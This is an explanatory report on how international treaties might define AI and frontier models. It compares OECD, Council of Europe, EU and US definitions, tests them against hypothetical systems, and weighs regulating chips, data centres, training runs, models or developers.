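# Defining artificial intelligence and frontier models in international treaty text

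## What a definition does in a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds the states that join it, its parties, only on what its text covers. A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore has to specify which systems, models, activities or developers it covers, or deliberately leave that open. The term "AI" does little to narrow this down, because people apply it to programs that play games, write text, predict protein structures and diagnose eye diseases, as Schuett (2019) pointed out in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. Much of the interest in a treaty concerns a far smaller group, frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Drafters can try to define that group by function, by the amount of computation used in training, by test results, or with a word such as "superintelligence".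 Each of these methods tends to include something unwanted or miss something important.

### Definition clauses, scope clauses and operative terms

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties between states. Its Article 2, "Use of terms", is a definition clause, which fixes what a term means for the purposes of that treaty. It defines "treaty" as an international agreement between states, in written form and governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document called an "accord" or "memorandum" can therefore still be a treaty.

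Article 1 is a scope clause, which sets the activities, actors or sectors to which a treaty applies. It limits the Convention to treaties between states, so a deal between a government and an AI company falls outside it. Under Article 3, this exclusion does not affect any legal force the deal may have on other grounds.

Scope clauses and definitions are easy to confuse, but Schuett distinguishes them by their grammar: "this regulation applies to AI" is scope, while "AI means..." is definition. In his account, scope also covers who must comply, where, and from when. The distinction matters in practice because a scope clause can narrow the effect of a definition that is too broad. A treaty could define AI so broadly that it takes in most software and then apply only to training in large data centres. But if the definition leaves a system out, a scope clause that uses the same term cannot bring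 it in.

The effect of a word in a treaty depends as much on where it appears as on what it means. A term is operative if a duty, a ban or a trigger depends on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a complete draft treaty with commentary, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. Its preamble, which sets out motives before the first article, includes a conviction that holding back AI capabilities will lower the chance of human extinction, a statement no state could violate. In Article I, each party undertakes not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, so "artificial superintelligence" is an operative term. Article IV prohibits any training run above a fixed amount of computation, so its operative terms are "training run" and the computation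 limit.

### How a reader arrives at the meaning

Under Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention, a reader interprets a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader considers all of these together. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text and commentary on which the Convention is based, explains that the text is presumed to be the authentic expression of the parties' intentions, so interpretation begins with the words rather than with a search for the intentions behind them. The ordinary meaning of a term depends on its context, which includes the whole treaty, with its preamble and annexes. A word in the preamble can therefore affect how a binding provision is read, even though the preamble itself creates no duty. The International Court of Justice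 has more than once used a preamble's statement of purpose to interpret a particular provision.

Suppose a treaty banned the "release of frontier models" and defined none of those words. A reader would start from their ordinary meaning. If another article dealt with files that anyone can download, that context would favour reading "release" as publication of the model itself. A preamble about biological weapons might support counting a model that is strong in biology and mediocre elsewhere as a frontier model. But the Commission's commentary cites the Court's repeated position that interpreters may not revise a treaty or read into it what it does not contain, expressly or by implication. A gap in a definition can therefore remain even if everyone agrees that it is unfortunate.

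Parties can also depart from ordinary usage. Article 31(4) gives a term a special meaning "if it is established that the parties so intended", and a definition clause is the clearest way to establish that intent. Without one, whoever claims the special meaning must prove it. The Commission's example is the *Eastern Greenland* case of 1933, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice took "Greenland" to mean the whole island, as it usually does on maps, and required the party alleging an unusual meaning to prove it. Without a definition, a state arguing that all the negotiators understood "frontier model" to mean only the three largest models would likewise have to prove it.

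It might want to produce the minutes. Article 32 allows recourse to the preparatory works (drafts, proposals, records of the negotiation) and to the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty, but only as supplementary means. They may confirm a meaning that Article 31 has already yielded. They may determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. The International Law Commission was wary of them because negotiating records are in many cases incomplete or misleading. It also declined to write a special rule for states that join later without having negotiated, on the ground that such a state can ask to see the records before it accedes. An understanding that matters belongs in the text. (What the parties later agree or do can also bear on meaning, as can the versions of a treaty in other languages.)

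### Who does the reading

These rules read like instructions to a judge, but often no court can hear the dispute, because international courts need the consent of the states before them. The parties to a treaty can agree to name a court or an arbitrator in it. Otherwise, a state may have made a standing declaration that accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but it can bring a case only against states that have accepted the same obligation, as the Court's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022) sets out. Iceland's declaration of February 2026 brought the number of states with such declarations to seventy-five, according to *International Law in Brief* (2026), a bulletin of the American Society of International Law. The United Nations has 193 members. Neither the United States nor China has a declaration in force.

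Some of the seventy-five states have accepted very little. Canada rewrote its declaration in August 2023, and its reservations now include a requirement that another state give at least six months' written notice before suing it. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, regards the combined effect of the reservations as effectively a withdrawal.

Ordinarily, then, each party's own lawyers decide what the treaty's words require of it and whether the other parties are complying. In 1978, for example, France and the United States disagreed over whether Pan American could fly from the American West Coast to Paris with a change to a smaller aircraft in London. According to *Air Services Arbitration France v. US* (2016), a case summary from the Institute for International Law and Justice, their 1946 agreement prohibited such changes within the two countries' own territory and had no provision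 on changes in a third country. France read the agreement as forbidding the London change, and when Pan American tried to operate the service on 3 May, its passengers could not get off in Paris. The United States proposed arbitration the next day and took its first steps in retaliation on 9 May, before France had agreed to arbitrate. A tribunal heard the question only because the two governments signed a special agreement on 11 July, which the United Nations report of the award reproduces.

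Both states in that case wanted a ruling. A party that prefers its own reading can withhold consent to one, leaving no court or tribunal to settle what the definition means. The definition then constrains that party mostly by being precise enough that others can recognize a self-serving reading.

### The technical vocabulary

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and architecture specifies the calculations that turn an input into an output. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. In 2023, ChatGPT was a system powered by the model GPT-3.5. The boundary is usually clear, but some components are harder to classify. A small trained add-on that modifies a model's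 parameters counts as part of the model, while a database that the model consults does not. The paper proposes these definitions for present-day neural networks, and "model" has no settled legal meaning. Sun and colleagues found five descriptions of "AI model", often conflicting, in a single 2024 document of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many laws copy.

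A training run is a computational process that adjusts a model's parameters. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a run on very large datasets from which the model learns general patterns. Post-training is any further training, for instance to make the model follow instructions or work through long tasks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also counts as post-training any training of an AI that existed before the treaty entered into force, even if engineers would call that training something else.

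FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps in training. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, while a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second. The H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, reaches 989 trillion operations per second in the number format that the draft treaty uses as its standard. At full speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about 400 years to perform 2×10^26.

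A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, under stated conditions and with a stated scoring rule. The conditions matter because the same model may do much better with more time or better tools.

### Five criteria for a definition

Schuett derived requirements for legal definitions from European and American law. A definition must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, must be precise and understandable, and should be practicable and flexible. These requirements suit a legislature, which can impose its terms and is backed by courts, but a treaty needs a somewhat different list.

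The idea of coverage applies to treaties almost unchanged. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers things the treaty was not meant to reach, and under-inclusive if it misses things the treaty was meant to reach. Both can be judged only against the treaty's purpose. For example, covering a chess program would be over-inclusive in a treaty to prevent catastrophe, but might be appropriate in one about fair play.

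Verifiability is how well other parties can check whether something falls under the definition and whether its owner is complying. A definition may be practicable at home because a domestic authority can demand documents, but a foreign government may have to rely on satellite images, chip sales and whatever inspections the treaty grants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification will probably be much easier if only the most capable systems matter, which favours narrow definitions.

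A definition is durable if it continues to cover the right things as the technology changes. Durability is especially hard for numerical definitions, because better algorithms and data keep increasing what developers can achieve with a given amount of training compute. Durability differs from resistance to gaming, which concerns developers who deliberately change a system's form, but not its substance, to escape the definition. Precision, a virtue on Schuett's list, also has a drawback here, because a precise limit shows evaders exactly where to stop.

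A definition must also be acceptable to the parties. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so even a well-drafted definition does not bind a state that will not sign.

The criteria conflict, as the draft by Scher and colleagues shows. It defines AI as any computational system whose tasks call for thought, planning or learning, or for action in the physical, social or digital world. They concede in their notes that this is possibly too broad, and that it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. Restricting the definition to machine learning would improve both coverage and verifiability, since frontier machine learning needs thousands of expensive chips that inspectors can look for. But it would also give researchers a reason to develop some other kind of AI that falls outside the definition and race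 ahead with that. Scher and colleagues therefore keep the broad wording, and avoid restricting software like spellcheckers by applying the main prohibitions only to training runs above a certain size.

That leaves the numerical limits as the part that will need updating. The draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change them immediately when delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it, and the Council's initial members are the United States and China. This makes the definition more durable, but every other state has to accept that the United States and China can tighten the limits after it signs.

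### Five test systems

This report tests every kind of definition against the five hypothetical systems below, assuming the treaty is meant to address large-scale harm from advanced AI. Such a treaty should exclude A and cover C. The other three are harder to classify, and reasonable drafters could disagree about B in particular.

- System A is a benefits calculator. Civil servants wrote its rules by hand, and it works out what a claimant is due. It has learned nothing from data and has no trained parameters.
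- System B is a specialised model for biological design, trained with 10^24 FLOP. It proposes new proteins and can do little else, but some of what it can propose might be dangerous.
- System C is a general-purpose model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, which its developer has released.
- System D is a distilled model, meaning that its developer trained it on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case C. Its own training took 5×10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of C's, and it nearly matches C at cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The figure is an ordinary one: Scher and colleagues put gpt-oss-120B, an existing model, at about the same amount.
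- System E is a model that its developer has not released. It began as a model that existed before the treaty, and long post-training since then has made it far more capable. Outsiders have had no chance to test it, and most of the computation behind it may date from a time when no treaty applied.

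## Defining AI by what it does

European law, American law and the first binding treaty on AI all use versions of a short definition of AI from the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy democracies. This functional definition identifies a system by what it does, such as inferring outputs from inputs, regardless of its size, cost or skill.

The OECD's members started work on it in 2018. They chose to define an "AI system" because that is a more tangible thing to make policy about than "AI". According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, a post summarising the organisation's explanatory memorandum on the definition, there is still no clear line between AI and other software, only a continuum. Optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into text, uses textbook AI methods, yet the general public no longer thinks of it as AI. A treaty that relied on the ordinary meaning of "AI" might therefore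 lose technologies as people got used to them, and a functional definition keeps them. (UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI took another course and declined to define the term.)

### The 2019 text and the 2023 revision

The OECD adopted its first definition in May 2019 and revised it in November 2023.

| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | a "machine-based system" | the same |
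| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Activity | makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same three, plus "content", after the words "such as" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
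| Variation | levels of autonomy | levels of autonomy and of "adaptiveness after deployment" |

The 2019 wording on objectives suits a program whose developer writes the goal into the code. It fits language models less well, because their developers train them to predict the next word on a huge body of human writing. Any further aims come from the data, so the engineers may not know what they are. Some recommender systems likewise learn what their users want only through feedback. Under the 2019 text, a developer could have argued that nobody had defined the objective in question. The revision removes that argument without implying that machines have purposes of their own. The memorandum, as the OECD post quotes it, traces every system's objectives back to a human who began its development, while allowing that some systems form sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems.

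"Content" covers the text, images and code that generative models produce. The revision came a year after the release of ChatGPT, and an essay is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The new word probably clarified the definition more than it extended it, since a language model writes by predicting one word after another, and its essays could arguably have counted as "predictions". But a treaty's meaning should not depend on whether the reader knows how language models work.

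Adaptiveness means that a system keeps changing after release, as when a speech recogniser adjusts to its owner's voice. This matters to regulators because a safety assurance given at release may not hold after the system changes. Someone would have to vouch for every future version under every possible stream of data, which is much harder than vouching for a fixed program, though automated testing during adaptation would help. The definition mentions adaptiveness only in its closing sentence, on how AI systems vary, so a system that never changes after release still counts as an AI system.

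The remaining change, from "make" to "infers", had the largest effect on coverage. Any program that prints a recommendation makes one, but under the revised text the system must also infer how to produce it.

### Article 2 of the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 2 adopts the OECD's 2023 definition almost word for word. In the explanatory report to the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) says it chose this definition because of the quality of the OECD's work and because it wanted to harmonise terms so that states can apply different AI instruments coherently in their own law. The second reason carried some weight in this negotiation because the United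 States, Japan, Canada and eight other non-member states took part as observers.

The drafters wanted the definition to be precise but abstract enough to outlast changes in the technology. They let each party specify it further in domestic law, as long as the party does not limit its scope. They also attached the convention's duties to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, meaning anything from design to retirement, and left out a closed list of those activities because the list might change. However, Article 2 copies the OECD's 2023 wording instead of referring to whatever definition the OECD has in force. If the OECD revises its definition again, as it did four and a half years after adopting the first one, the parties will have to amend the convention or keep the old wording.

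The explanatory report also excludes software that Article 2 does not, contrasting AI systems with "simpler traditional software systems" that run on rules defined solely by people. The report's opening states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, although it may help readers understand it. Nothing in Article 2 itself would stop a party from treating hand-written software as AI, or from denying that a borderline program was hand-written.

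The convention is not yet in force. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, and it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months. The Council of Europe (2026) counted twenty-one signatories after Albania signed in June 2026. Its monthly list, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), shows that the European Union ratified on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe recorded the ratification of Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, and its list for November shows no others. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs three ratifications, at least two of them from member states.

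Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives some reasons for the delay. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote, a legal review and new domestic rules. Once the convention enters into force, a Conference of the Parties would also begin interpreting it and monitoring how states carry it out. Until that body meets, the parties have no shared forum under the convention for deciding what Article 2 covers.

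### The European and American versions

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 keeps the OECD's "infers" and its list of outputs but moves the OECD's closing sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness into the main definition. An AI system under the Act is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. Autonomy appears to be a condition, but it is easy to meet because the Act's recitals require only some degree of independence from human involvement, which a spam filter has. The recitals also state that the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined solely by people. The Council of Europe's explanatory report has the same exclusion, but the Act's carries more legal weight because the recitals are part of the Act.

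In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on this definition, which do not bind the courts. The guidelines exclude some kinds of software, including basic data processing, simple statistical prediction and classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer). One of their examples of a classical heuristic is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions without having learned from data. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was mainly a program of this type. The two official readings of the same verb therefore differ on Deep Blue, which the OECD post treats as an AI system because engineers gave it the rules for legal moves and it found good moves largely by reasoning about how the game might go.

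The difference could matter for the treaty because the EU declared on ratifying that it would apply the convention to private actors through the AI Act, and that other EU law might also apply, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The working definition for companies in Europe is therefore largely the Act's. If the Commission's reading excludes a program that Article 2 covers, the EU must cover that program through its other laws. Otherwise it will have narrowed the treaty's definition, which parties may specify further but not narrow. Excluding a chess program is unlikely to cause a dispute, but a hand-built search program of the same design could allocate school places or choose whom to inspect.

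American federal law still uses the 2019 wording. The definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which Congress enacted with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, refers to "human-defined objectives" and contains neither "infers" nor "content" in its main sentence. A second sentence describes AI systems as perceiving environments, abstracting those perceptions into models "in an automated manner", and using the models to formulate options. (Separately from this definition, the US government's official name for AI of any kind has been "superintelligence" since September 2026.) The United States has therefore signed a convention whose definition is one revision ahead of its own statute. The difference matters little for large models, which meet both definitions. It could matter for simple systems, because their status under the American text depends on whether the second sentence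 is a condition or only a description.

### Which element excludes ordinary software

A 1980s payroll program that takes hours worked and a tax code and prints a payslip meets several elements of the OECD definition. It is machine-based, as is all software, so that element excludes only clerks and paper procedures. Its objective, to pay people correctly, may appear nowhere in the code, but implicit objectives count. The memorandum's example of an objective implicit in rules is a driving system that must stop at a red light, where the underlying aim is to obey the law or avoid an accident. The payslip counts as an output because the words "such as" keep the list of outputs open, and it can influence an environment because it leads to a payment. Autonomy and adaptiveness exclude nothing, since the OECD text states only that systems vary in both.

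The definition then depends on the word "infers" to exclude the payroll program. A sceptic can object that it does not, because in both logic and machine learning "inference" covers nearly everything a computer does. In logic, applying a general rule to a particular case is the standard example of inference: everyone on this tax code pays 20 per cent, this employee is on this tax code, therefore this employee pays 20 per cent. In machine learning, "inference" usually means only running a trained model to get an output, and a trained model applies fixed arithmetic to its input, as the payroll program does.

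In the memorandum, according to the OECD post, "infer how to generate outputs" also refers to the period when developers build the system and derive a model from data or other inputs. This makes "how" the important word. Training produced the steps a language model follows from prompt to reply, whereas a programmer wrote every step of the payroll program. On this reading, the phrase excludes the payroll program, and engineers recognise the distinction.

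The answer does not account for systems such as Deep Blue, whose knowledge people supplied by hand. The OECD includes knowledge-based systems because they may reason in complex ways while running, but how complex the reasoning must be is a question of degree. The answer also admits some very simple software. A spreadsheet that fits a straight line to last year's sales and extends it into next year has derived from data how to generate a prediction. The Commission excludes simple statistical prediction, apparently to keep out such software, but nothing in the definition itself does so. The OECD accepts much of this, since the post describes the definition as inclusive, covering both simple and complex systems. The objection that "infers" excludes nothing is therefore wrong, but the word does leave it unclear whether a wide range of simple software counts as AI.

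### The five test systems

System A, the benefits calculator, is in that band. The Council of Europe's explanatory report and the recitals of the AI Act would both exclude it because people wrote all its rules. But suppose the ministry puts the same rules into a knowledge base and adds a general-purpose reasoning engine, which works out for each claimant which rules apply and in what order. Every claimant receives the same payment as before, so a foreign inspector who could see only the payments could not tell which version was running. The OECD counts knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that "AI" typically covers, so the rewritten calculator could reasonably be called an AI system. The explanatory report would presumably still exclude it because people defined all the rules.

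The other four fit the definition without this difficulty. B infers from a specification how to generate a protein sequence, which is content, and someone can make the protein. The word "content" seems intended for systems like C. D learned from C's outputs instead of human writing, but the OECD allows the input used to build a system to come from machines as well as people. E is unreleased, but the definition does not require release. A model that anyone is running already has some interface around it, so the definition's use of "system" rather than "model" should not exclude B to E.

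This result satisfies the minimum for a treaty against large-scale harm, which should exclude A and cover C. But the definition also covers spam filters, music recommenders and speech recognisers on the same terms as C, D and E, and it does not rank them. A drafter who wanted to treat D as nearly equal to C, or E as more worrying than either, would need a reason from outside the definition.

### When breadth is affordable

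Whether this breadth is a defect depends on what the treaty requires for the systems it covers. The Council of Europe convention requires rather little for harmless ones. Under Article 1, a party's measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm. Parties must "adopt or maintain" such measures, so existing legislation or administrative practice may be enough. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the convention does not aim to regulate AI technologies as such or to create new human rights. If Article 2 covers a spam filter, the state considers the risk and, on finding little, takes no further action.

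Under-inclusion would be the more serious mistake in a human rights treaty. The explanatory report lists the distribution of social welfare benefits among the uses that could damage human rights, and a claimant who loses an income to a faulty rule is just as badly off if a civil servant wrote the rule by hand. Arguably, then, the treaty should cover System A. The drafters would presumably answer that ordinary human rights law protects the claimant anyway.

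An overly broad definition does more harm in a treaty that limits or bans development. An undertaking not to develop "AI systems", in the OECD's sense, would outlaw the spam filter along with C. Scaling the duty to risk does not solve this, because someone has to assess the risk. The convention leaves that to each party, which is tolerable when the people at risk are mostly within that party's jurisdiction and can turn to its courts. But a state that rated its own frontier training run as low-risk would gain an advantage over its rivals while much of the danger fell on people elsewhere, so the other parties would be unlikely to leave that judgement to it.

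The convention's scope clause, Article 3, would also serve such a treaty badly. It exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence, and a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The convention covers C because its developer has released it. E meets the definition in Article 2 but may still escape the convention while its developer keeps it in the laboratory, which is when a treaty on dangerous development would most need to apply to it.

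The functional definition can still help limit development, but it is not enough on its own. According to the OECD post, applying the definition in a specific context may require additional criteria to narrow it. The AI Act adds separate rules for general-purpose models, including a threshold for training compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues likewise pairs its broad definition with a size limit for training runs, below which its main prohibitions do not apply. The broad definition is meant to cover new kinds of AI, but one that needed very little computation would fall below the limit and so outside the main prohibitions. A broad definition is worth having only if some duty, perhaps to report or to accept inspection, applies to everything it covers.

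The strongest argument for borrowing the OECD's wording is that states have already accepted it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, which all signed the convention, though China has not. But Portfolio describes the convention as broad and flexible enough that states can improve their reputations by signing it without immediately changing their domestic rules. The signatories have not yet had to consider whether they would accept the same definition if it came with a ban.

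## Choosing what to regulate: chips, facilities, training runs, models or developers

Even with an agreed definition of AI, a treaty must attach its duties to something that a state can count, report, limit or open to inspection. The candidates are chips, the facilities that house them, training runs, the resulting models and the developers responsible. They differ in how easily a foreign inspector can find them and in how closely they are related to the danger. Chips are easy to count, but a count shows little about how the chips are used. A model may be the direct source of harm, but it is a file that anyone holding it can copy.

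### Chips

A clause on chips could require states to register AI processors such as Nvidia's H100, keep them at declared sites or refuse to export them to certain countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules on frontier AI.

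The main argument for regulating chips is that few companies can make them. Belfield counts one to three suppliers at many steps in the supply chain, compared with six to 59 for each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than twenty plants make leading AI chips. With existing technology, inspectors could follow new chips from those plants to a data centre, check a random sample against a registry and use cameras to confirm that nobody moves them. Chips that report their own location would require less access, but Scher and Thiergart expect secure versions to take at least two years, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could make another device answer in its place.

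The clause also has to define which chips it covers. The United States has been trying to do this since October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

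Nvidia's A100 just exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way.

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the interconnect test. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, and a data-centre chip also needed one if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau added it to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many smaller chips. A second tier, with lighter licensing terms for some destinations, began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

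| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | no | no |

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the 2023 rule. Its processing score is about a seventh of the H100's and falls just below the second tier. But neither of the rule's tests measured how fast a chip reads from its memory, and the H20 does that faster than the H100, which makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and interconnect speeds. The January 2026 revision kept the 2023 thresholds for deciding which chips need a licence. For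 sales to China, the Bureau now considers applications case by case if the chip's processing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

One government made all these changes alone. If the 2022 thresholds had been written into a treaty, closing the A800 gap would have required the agreement of the parties, possibly including the country buying the chips.

Any such threshold leaves some hardware uncovered. Scher and Thiergart adopt the American criteria for simplicity but warn that someone might pool consumer gaming chips for a large training run. They add that a lost or stolen AI chip is hard to find because from a distance it looks like any other computer part. A chip clause excludes System A, the benefits calculator, which needs no such hardware. It treats the other four test systems alike, and treats a music recommender running on the same chips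 no differently.

### Facilities

A clause on data centres would need to set a minimum size, in megawatts or number of AI chips, and state whether two sites joined by a fast cable count as one. The largest sites take long enough to build to give other states some warning. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the shortest planned build for a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months.

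Smaller sites are much harder to identify. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, and another that over 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. A treaty that covered every site above 5 megawatts would therefore include many with no AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks.

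Small sites matter because a developer can spread one training run over several of them. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a state that needs 100,000 chips places 5,000 in each of twenty data centres. If splitting them up raised the cost by 30 per cent, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it. Scher and Thiergart conclude that searching for secret data centres might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips were a concern, but that tracking chips is more reliable. They would still monitor data centres as a second layer.

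A limit in megawatts also loosens with time, because chips do more computing per watt each year. Scher and Thiergart cite a yearly improvement of about 1.6 times. At that rate, a site just under the limit could do about ten times as much computing after five years.

### Training runs

A limit on training runs applies before there is a dangerous model for anyone to steal or publish. Belfield favours it for this reason, and because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each once or twice a year as of 2024. Governments could first require notice of a planned run and later require approval. The clause would have to define when a run begins and ends and which operations count towards its size, and developers would have some room to split or relabel the work.

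Observers outside a building cannot identify a training run by the power its chips draw, because chips also draw power when they run models for customers. Verification therefore requires an account of how the chips were used. The operator logs what its chips did, inspectors re-run a sample of the logged jobs, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

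Distributed training is a problem for inspectors even when they know where every chip is. Suppose the limit on a training run is 10^26 FLOP. An H100 at full speed would need about 28 million chip-hours to reach it, and a site with 5,000 H100s has about 44 million chip-hours in a year. To show that it had not reached the limit, the operator would have to account for a little over a third of those hours. If twenty such sites might be working together, they have 876 million chip-hours between them, and the operators would have to account for about 97 per cent.

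Re-running jobs also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and Scher and Thiergart say creating one might take years. They consider limits on interconnect more promising. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Interconnect speed failed as an export criterion because Nvidia could lower it and still sell a chip useful for training, but inspectors with access to the building could keep it far lower than any customer would accept.

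A rule on training runs misses System D, whose own run was too small, and it may miss the part of System E's training that came before the treaty. It also does not restrict how people use a finished model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on detecting unauthorised development and leaves forbidden uses, such as putting AI into nuclear systems, to future work. Finke points out that a cap on computation would not even pause AI progress, because data and algorithms could still improve.

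### Models

Of the five objects, the model is the closest to the harm. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Supporters argue that such laws place the burden on developers and leave users free to apply the technology as they wish. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, describes this argument but opposes the approach.

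The clause would have to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because developers make models by adjusting older ones, combining them and adding software to them. Counting every small adjustment as a new model would create too much paperwork. But if only models trained from scratch counted as new, System E would be treated as the same model that existed before the treaty.

An inspector can test a model, but only the one the developer provides. Secure hardware could confirm that the developer is running that same model, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand tampering by a capable state. The hardware could not confirm that the developer has no other model. Once a model is in use, inspectors would have to monitor every copy, which is realistic only if the model's files have never left a few guarded buildings.

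Some risks also arise when models are used together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has it. Systems B and C could form such a pair, with C planning the work and B designing the proteins. Both models could pass if a clause required only that each be assessed separately.

### Developers

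Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build frontier AI. They compare these companies with banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. American law therefore regulates much of finance by institution, but it regulates drugs product by product because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A rule about the properties of a particular model would not cover a frontier developer that leaves a valuable algorithm badly guarded, hires a saboteur or uses an untrustworthy model to build the next one.

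A duty on the company can cover all of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, that a developer should regularly disclose any major new capability in whatever it is training, storing or running. Nobody would have to decide whether last month's update produced a new model, and the duty would cover System E before its release. An inspector would look at accounts, internal procedures and staff as well as machines. Interviews and whistleblowers would be especially useful here, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for many kinds of claim.

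Their illustrative clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on "covered artificial intelligence research and development", or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect a spending threshold to need less updating than a threshold for models, because companies change more slowly than their products. But the sample text defines the covered research partly by its aim of producing reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". The spending test therefore still depends on a definition of advanced AI, and a company could argue that half its budget went to less advanced work.

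Three American states have adopted laws that combine model and developer tests. Under California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, shows that a "large" frontier developer and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use.

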